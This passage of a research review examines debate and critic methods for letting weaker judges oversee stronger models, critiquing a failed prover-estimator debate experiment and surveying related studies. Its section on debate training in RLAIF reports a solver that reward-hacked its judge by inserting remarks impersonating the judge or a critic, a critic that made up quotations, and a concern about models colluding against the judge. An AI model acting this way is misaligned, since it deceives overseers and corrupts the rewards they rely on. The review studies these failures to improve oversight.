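The missing combining rule may matter most. In the theory, all parties agree on the rule before the debate starts, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* points out that a debater can be made to lose immediately if the rule rejects their decomposition. Guan and Hou had no such rule, so their prover could write subclaims that had no bearing on the claim. But nobody has such a rule for free-form statements about a story, so anyone who trains this protocol on QuALITY will face the same problem.

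The theory has also changed since then. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem, which came from how they had defined stability. The corrected theorem allows the AND rule, which the earlier version excluded, but the reward it guarantees an honest prover shrinks quickly as the tree grows. With q subclaims per claim and d levels of splitting, the guaranteed reward is 1/q^(d+1). For three subclaims and two levels, that is 1/27, or about 0.04 per debate.

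### What happened in training

For comparison, Guan and Hou first ran debates on 300 held-out questions without updating either model. The estimator's Brier score, averaged over each set of three debates, varied widely.

With the 1-billion-parameter models, the Brier score had fewer very high spikes but did not improve steadily. The estimator's accuracy, averaged over five iterations at a time, stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few positive spikes.

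The prover also barely changed. Its KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far its output probabilities have moved, stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou say a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

With larger models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, the Brier score still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days and 200 GB of graphics memory for 120 iterations, enough for only 24 prover updates if it followed the same schedule.

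The paper describes two further baselines: a single model that answers directly, and an ordinary debate in which a challenger picks the subclaim. It gives no results for either. It also says that Guan and Hou computed accuracy on held-out questions separately, but it does not report that accuracy. Its six figures show the estimator's scores and the prover's rewards and losses during the runs. So the paper does not show whether training made the models better or worse at choosing the right option, or how prover-estimator debate compares with asking the model directly.

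### A debate that wandered off

Guan and Hou include one transcript from the trained 3-billion-parameter model. They observe that the first subclaim does not represent the root claim, and that the leaf below it is not directly related to that subclaim. The estimator gives probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though its prompt contains the whole passage.

A debate about Mara that failed in the same way might look like this (the claims and numbers are invented).

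| Level | Claim | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Root | "Better pay" is the correct answer to why Mara quit | 0.5 |
| First subclaim | Mara was unhappy with the foreman | 0.5 |
| Leaf | The foreman kept papers in his desk | 0.5 |

The oracle would correctly mark the leaf as true, because the report was in the desk. But this does not show whether Mara was unhappy with the foreman, and even if she was, that would not support the claim that she left for better pay. The debate has therefore used its only check on a fact that is consistent with every option.

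An estimate of 0.5 may be sensible for the first subclaim, but it is poor for the leaf, which one sentence of the story settles. The transcript therefore shows two faults. The prover cannot write a decomposition, and the estimator cannot or does not look things up. Training on the Brier score addresses only the second fault.

### What one leaf can say about an answer

According to Guan and Hou, the oracle's verdict on the leaf labels the subclaims on the path and ultimately determines whether the answer is correct, but they do not give the rule for doing this. No rule could do it reliably, because the case for a wrong answer can include true subclaims such as A1 ("Another employer offered Mara better pay"). The original protocol uses the verdict only to settle a payoff.

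When the leaf has drifted away from the root claim, judging the answer by its leaf can be less accurate than rejecting every answer. Suppose a quarter of the candidate answers are right, and 60% of the leaves are true whether or not the answer is right. Accepting an answer whenever its leaf is true would then give the right verdict 45% of the time (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4), while rejecting every answer would be right 75% of the time.

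Wrong labels also make the estimator's results hard to interpret. If 40% of the labels were wrong at random, an estimator that could classify every subclaim correctly would agree with the labels only 60% of the time. It would get its best Brier score, 0.24, by assigning a probability of 0.6 to true subclaims and 0.4 to false ones. Its results would look much like those of the estimator in the experiment, with accuracy near 0.6 and probabilities near one half.

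The estimator was probably as bad as it looked in the transcript, but we can't tell from the reported numbers whether the estimator was bad or the labels were. Guan and Hou could easily have checked the labels by counting how often the verdict passed up from the leaf agreed with QuALITY's answer key.

### Reading the other numbers

An accuracy of 0.6 is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the subclaims are true. If 60% were true, an estimator could score 0.6 by giving every subclaim a probability of 0.51. The paper reports neither this share nor balanced accuracy, which would have avoided the problem.

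Guan and Hou point out a fault in the Brier scores. In the run without training, some episodes appeared to score a perfect zero because the estimator had not produced a valid probability, and these zeros lowered the average. If the same thing happened during training, it could have hidden real progress. For example, if an untrained estimator gives invalid output in a fifth of its debates and scores 0.25 in the rest, the reported average is 0.20. If training then fixes the format and lowers the true score to 0.20, the reported average stays the same.

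An easy remedy is to avoid asking the model for a written number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest taking the estimate from the probability the model assigns to its answer, or sampling several answers and counting how often each one appears. Either method would also give finer estimates than a small model is likely to write out.

Some of the fluctuation would appear even with a perfectly calibrated estimator. For example, an estimator that always states 0.8 or 0.2 and is on the right side 80% of the time has a Brier score of 0.04 when it is right and 0.64 when it is wrong, or 0.16 on average. If three debates contain six subclaims and its mistakes are independent, its average score over them will be 0.04, 0.14 or 0.24 nine times in ten. A jagged line is therefore weak evidence that nothing was learned. Scoring a fixed set of a few hundred labelled subclaims every few iterations would have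 given a much smoother line.

An honest prover facing a truthful estimator should earn only about 0.04 per debate in the example above, so a prover reward near zero is not in itself a failure. Here, though, the estimator was far from truthful. Against an estimate of 0.5, a prover that knew whether the leaf was true would gain 0.5 in the last round of the original protocol by saying which way the estimate was off. So either the prover did not know, or Guan and Hou's reward gave it no credit for knowing. Both explanations remain possible because they give no formula for the reward.

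### Is the failure structural?

Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not a result of small models or a flawed implementation. In support, they match four assumptions in the theory to four observations of what went wrong, but each observation has a more ordinary explanation.

| Assumption | What they observed | A more ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator is well calibrated | Noisy Brier scores without consistent improvement | Wrong labels and few debates per measurement |
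| Decompositions are stable | Subclaims drift from their parents | A small model wrote them, and no reward or rule discouraged drift |
| Each model adapts to the other | The prover hardly moves and earns little | About 20 updates, with a penalty for moving |
| The oracle is reliable | Rewards only weakly related to correctness | A leaf says little about the answer even when the oracle is right |

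The second row also wrongly equates coherence with stability (robustness to small errors in the subclaims). A decomposition can be coherent and still depend on every one of its subclaims, as the case for option B does. Guan and Hou used majority voting at the leaves to reflect the stability requirement, but voting doesn't make the argument stable. It makes each leaf label more reliable, but the argument above the leaves is just as sensitive to an error in any label.

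The limitations they list point towards the ordinary explanations. They name the small models, the limited computing power, the shallow trees and the lack of supervision of the decompositions, which they say probably made the oracle's verdicts noisier. They also say that the experiment never measured obfuscation, the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

The paper's abstract claims more than the results support. According to Guan and Hou, the agents "converge to degenerate strategies that exploit estimator weaknesses" or collapse into uninformative ones. But the prover hardly changed from its starting point, so it did not converge to anything. To show that the incentives produce bad strategies, an experiment would need a prover that changes a great deal, raises its reward and still argues for wrong answers. The abstract also mentions an analysis of the models' internal representations,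 which the paper does not contain. Guan and Hou are more careful in the discussion section, where they say that the results do not refute prover-estimator debate.

The runs with larger models are the best evidence that size was not the only problem, since an eightfold increase brought no visible gain. But they used the same reward and labelling method, so they would also have failed if the labels were at fault. And 8 billion parameters may not be enough. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tested existing models without this kind of training and found that debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. One pair for which debate failed on code and mathematics had a 4-billion-parameter judge. An estimator's job differs from a judge's, but it also has to follow an argument and compare it with the evidence.

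The direct-answer baseline would have helped show whether the experiment could test the theory. The guarantee for honest provers requires that the model be able to answer its own subclaims. If a 1-billion-parameter model answers QuALITY questions at little better than chance, it probably can't do this, and the experiment's results then couldn't contradict the theory.

The structural reading still has some merit. The theory assumes an agreed rule for combining subclaims, a prover that can find a suitable decomposition, and an estimator that responds well to it. Training has to produce the prover and the estimator from rewards that depend on all three. When the subclaims are incoherent, the labels carry little information, so the estimator learns little and the prover gets no useful feedback on its subclaims. Guan and Hou describe this loop, and a larger model could also get stuck in it if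 its initial decompositions were poor. Their experiment makes the loop plausible but cannot show how good the initial decompositions must be to avoid it.

### A staged test

Guan and Hou propose to rebuild the experiment one part at a time. Each stage would test a different explanation for the failure.

| Stage | What they would do | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Oracle | Use leaf claims that a program can check, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage, and measure how much the rewards vary | Noisy labels prevented learning |
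| 2. Decompositions | Have an untrained model write subclaims, measure how well they fit their parents and keep a clean set | The starting model could not write usable subclaims |
| 3. Estimator alone | Train it on the clean set until its Brier score improves on new subclaims | The estimator could not learn the task even with good data |
| 4. Frozen estimator | Restrict the prover to a few types of subclaim, such as "quote evidence" or "contradiction", and compare with free-form ones | Free-form subclaims left the prover too much room to drift |
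| 5. Joint training | Update both models again, with a slower prover and a stricter penalty for moving | Two models changing at once destabilised each other |
| 6. Obfuscation | Use deep trees, hidden flaws and subclaims that are costly to check | The protocol does not resist obfuscated arguments |

The order makes sense, because a failure at any stage would be hard to interpret if an earlier part were still broken. For example, if the estimator failed at stage 3 with clean labels, the prover could not be the cause. Stage 6 would be the first to test what the protocol was designed for.

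Some stages need adjusting. At stage 2, Guan and Hou suggest measuring fit by how similar a subclaim is to its parent, or by whether one follows from the other. A near-copy of the parent would score highest on both measures but be no easier to check. Stage 4 changes both the estimator and the form of the subclaims, so the free-form comparison needs the same frozen estimator. The stricter penalty at stage 5 seems wrong for a prover that hardly moved. It would make sense only if the earlier stages had produced a prover that moved too fast.

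No stage varies the size of the models or the number of prover updates, although these are the simplest explanations. Testing model size would take fairly little compute, because a larger model could go through the first three stages without any reinforcement learning. Training a second estimator on shuffled labels would also help, because if it did as well as the first, then the first had learned nothing from the real labels.

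Results for every stage from the fourth onwards should include question accuracy, alongside the two baselines that Guan and Hou described. Better calibration on subclaims does little to help a supervisor if the system still accepts "better pay".

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment or another trained version of prover-estimator debate. Guan and Hou could not get a calibrated estimator to work. The random-sampling protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* does not need one, but training it would still require a prover that writes coherent subclaims and a rule for combining them.

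## What happens when a weaker judge checks a stronger model's answer

Guan and Hou's models learned too little to show whether checking an answer helps a supervisor who could not have produced it. Other researchers have tested this using people and existing models as judges. In some experiments the judge lacks the evidence, and in others the judge has the evidence but is less capable than the model being checked. A method that helps in the first case may not help in the second.

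### One judge for each step

In 2020, the research organisation Ought tested subclaim checking with people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert argued for the claim with subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined the argument.

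The judges never saw the review, and each judged a step without seeing the other steps. Some estimated how likely a subclaim was to be true, given its quotations. Others estimated how likely the root claim was to be true if all its subclaims were, which checked the inference, as Entailer does. At least four people judged each step, and under the AND rule a root claim passed only if every step passed.

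| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Root claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Root claim, subclaims and quotations, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures are optimistic because Ought chose two settings for each row after seeing the results: how to combine several people's estimates for a step, and how high the combined estimate must be for the step to pass. It picked the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping over 80% of the accepted claims true. With a more ordinary pair of settings, accuracy on the full trees fell to 59%. The difference between the last two rows is too small to show that subclaims helped more than quotations alone.

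Even with the favourable settings, the judges rejected more than half of the true claims. The average tree had 4.2 steps, so we would expect about this rejection rate if each step of a true tree had an independent 81% chance of passing. The experts caused some of the rejections by making mistakes when they chose claims or built the trees.

Ought also examined nine false claims that had passed under the more ordinary settings. In eight, the judges had not noticed that a piece of evidence was missing. One root claim said the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that its spread excited the reviewer. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its political statement. The second expert could not point this out because the rules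 allowed only quotations, which cannot show that something is absent.

Other judges made mistakes because they saw too little of the source text. For example, a claim that one film was about high-school activists was based on quotations that called the characters "kids" and "brats", but details scattered through the review, such as one character's college degree, showed that they were adults.

The claims appeared without rival options, so the experiment is close to the root-claim format. It suggests two changes to a debate about Mara. The opponent should be able to write its own claims, because it could quote the refused offer against A2 but had nothing to quote to show that B3 is missing. A judge of a single subclaim should also be able to look at the surrounding text.

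### Debates about a hidden passage

Early debate experiments on QuALITY also kept the text from the judges, who read arguments for two options, one right and one wrong, and chose between them. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew the passage wrote one argument for each option, and the arguments did not help the judges. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* added a round of counter-arguments, and the debate still did not help.

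Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, that debates between people who could reveal short quotations did help judges find the right answer. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. In debate, 46% of the judges' errors came from mistakes by the honest debater, which better debaters would make less often. In consultancy, 52% of the errors came from the expert withholding relevant evidence from the judge, which a more skilled expert would do more often.

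In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Much of this gain may come from access to the evidence. The debaters had a tool that marked a quotation as verified if it matched the passage. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, a model judge's accuracy fell. When they kept only the quotations, its accuracy was higher than with the full debate, so the debaters' own words had on balance helped the wrong side. The debaters and judges in this experiment differed only in what they could read. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong option is right.

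Results from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also suggest that judges benefit less from the exchange between debaters than from seeing a case for each option. On hard questions, judges scored 56.7% after one model argued for one option, 62.0% after two models argued separately for the two options, and 65.7% after a debate. On easy questions, the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. Judges were about as accurate after one round of debate as after two.

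A supervisor who has no time to read the story about Mara is in the same position as these judges. The supervisor can settle A2 with a verified quotation in which Mara turns the offer down. Quotations would be less useful on a hard chemistry question, where the supervisor may read every relevant sentence and still not understand why the answer is wrong.

### When the judge can see everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this harder case. A proposer wrote an answer and argued for it. The same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

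The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The tasks were not multiple-choice, and a program could check every answer. The gain in the table is the change in macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers.

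| Task | Proposer and critic (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
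| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but criticism made it much better at judging a stronger model's solutions. So checking can help a supervisor who could not have produced the answer. These puzzles are well suited to checking, though, because a checker can test a proposed rule on the examples.

When debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong answers. This false-pass rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the judges rejected about as many right answers as before. Elasky and colleagues consider approving a wrong answer the more serious mistake in training because it rewards bad reasoning.

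They explain the split between the pairs with two conditions. First, the critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does when the judge sees only the problem and the answer. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic's advantage was about zero. In all five pairs, models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone was not enough for a gain.

Second, the judge must check the criticism rather than summarise it. If a critic objects that Mara turned the offer down, the judge should look up the relevant sentence, not just write that the critic disagrees. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the written reasoning behind samples of correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had done its own checking. In the three pairs that gained, the judges did so in at least 88% of cases, with or without a critic. With gpt-oss, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy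 to 31% in debate.

In the judge-critic pairs where the judge's score improved, it ended within 3 points of the critic's. Copying the critic would also produce this result. The judges' written reasoning suggests that they did more than copy, but they ended up only about as reliable as the critic. The gain therefore depends on a critic that tries to be right, and nobody had trained these critics to win.

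Argument after the opening statements made no measurable difference. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases.

The explanation is based on five pairs. A measurement unrelated to debate would rank the three successful pairs above the other two by chance one time in ten. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show which condition matters, or whether a general difference in ability explains the results instead. The first Qwen pair's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. For subclaim checking, the first condition at least suggests an easy test, which is to give the critic and the judge the same labelled subclaims and see whether the critic does better.

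### Training on the judge's verdicts

A judge that works well on existing models may fail once its verdicts are used to train a model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model judge supplies the reward, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. This is called *reward hacking*. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic prevents it.

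Google DeepMind researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems with free-form answers. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the model being trained could at the start, but that model soon overtook it. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In debate, a critic argued against the solution before the vote, and its reward was the remaining share. One model learned to be both solver and critic, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

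Without a critic, the reward kept rising while true accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The solver had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak, since a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

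The critic also learned to hack the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues limited its criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. Even then it quibbled over the wording of problems, and against a deliberately weakened judge it made up quotations. The critic was rewarded for a false criticism whenever the judge believed it, whereas in RLAC an outside validator has to confirm an error before the critic is rewarded.

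Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, partly accept this. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer, so they consider a dishonest critic harmless if it leads to correct answers. But they worry that the word limit may exclude valid criticism that takes longer to explain. They also warn that the method assumes the models are not already inclined to collude against the judge.

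It is less clear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic did no better than having none. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result. As a substitute for training that takes less compute, it sampled many answers and criticisms and used the judge's scores to select the best. An ordinary prompted critic improved the accuracy of the selected answers, and selecting stronger criticisms produced no detectable further improvement. But the main experiments covered only 28 questions, and a critic cannot learn tricks that work on every question through selection.

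The value of a rebuttal seems to depend on the judge and the task. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit with their normal judge, but when they weakened the judge, a rebuttal restored much of the lost performance. Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals helped on programming and grid puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

In the DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues had the solver write in short numbered steps without a critic, and accuracy peaked lower than the baseline and fell quickly. But the judge still gave one verdict on the whole solution instead of checking each step as a separate subclaim.

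The judge also had to decide only whether the final answer was right. If the critic exposed a bad step, the judge still had to work out the answer, because a solution with a bad step can reach the right answer. Under the AND rule, the judge could have rejected the argument at that step.

### Finding errors and confirming them

One serious error is also enough to reject a proof. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) separates finding errors from confirming them. The goal is to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while wrongly rejecting no more than a fixed share of valid ones, such as 5%. In the terms used earlier, a 5% limit means keeping the true-pass rate at 95% or more while making the false-pass rate as low as possible.

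1. A model splits the proof into two consecutive parts and splits each part again, which gives up to seven pieces including the whole proof.
2. It looks for errors in each piece, with the full problem and proof still in view.
3. A second step, the validator, takes each proposed error separately and judges whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. It does this 16 times per error.
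4. The method rejects the proof if the share of votes against it on any single error passes a threshold.

The validator is essential because a wider search produces more false alarms. If the search raises 20 false alarms about a valid proof and the validator has an independent 1% chance of wrongly confirming each one, the proof fails 18% of the time. Keeping the failure rate below 5% would require an error rate of about 0.25% per alarm.

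The table shows the share of invalid proofs rejected when the verifier, gpt-oss-120b, was allowed to reject at most 5% of valid ones. Nie and colleagues chose relatively weak models as verifiers to simulate problems beyond the verifier's ability.

| Proofs | 16 votes on the whole proof | Finding and confirming errors | With a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
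| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The Putnam figures may be too high. The valid proofs there are official solutions and the invalid ones come from language models, so a validator could raise its score by recognising the style. Nie and colleagues also set the thresholds on the test proofs, and a developer who had to set them in advance would probably do somewhat worse. Still, the method beat voting on all three sets, and on the research proofs it did so at every computing budget they tried.

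Splitting the proofs more finely exposed more invalid ones at first, but most of the gain came by the second round. Many of the Putnam proofs had no useful splits left by then. On Hard2Verify, the untrained validator already confirmed nearly all the serious errors that the search had found. The invalid proofs it accepted were mostly ones where the search had missed the error, and more splitting or more votes do not help if the search never finds it.

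Nie and colleagues also found that the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.90 for judgements of single proposed errors and 0.68 for judgements of whole proofs. The two numbers come from different cases, and the first doesn't account for the work of finding the error. The comparison still supports the central assumption of subclaim checking, that a specific question is easier to judge than a general one. Showing judges the whole proof also avoids the loss of context that misled some of Ought's judges.

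### Rejecting an answer for the right reason

A judge can reject a wrong answer without knowing what is wrong with it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors. Models had to say whether a solution was flawed and, if so, name the error. Some of the solutions answer questions from multiple-choice tests, including GPQA, but the models judged the written reasoning rather than choosing among options. The table gives the best model's score on each task, with F1 out of 100 for the verdicts.

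| Material | Verdict (F1) | Right error named | Right error named by human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam solutions | 93.7 | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| GPQA Diamond solutions | 79.9 | 69.1% | Not measured |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 97.0 | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Such arguments with the right conclusion but faulty reasons | Not measured | 40.1% | 26.4% |

F1 and the share of errors named are different measures, so the gap between them has no exact meaning. Comparing models on each measure is more informative. On the GPQA solutions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at naming the error. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

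In the last row, the argument reaches the right conclusion about a program for the wrong reasons, and both models and people usually failed to say what was wrong with the argument. Some of these failures may reflect disagreement about how to describe an error, since the experts often disagreed with one another. Recchia and colleagues also used a language model to decide whether two descriptions matched.

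The same thing can happen with subclaims. For example, a judge may reject option A because she wrongly rejects subclaim A1, and never notice that A2 is false. An experimenter can detect this by recording which subclaim the judge rejected and checking whether it is false.
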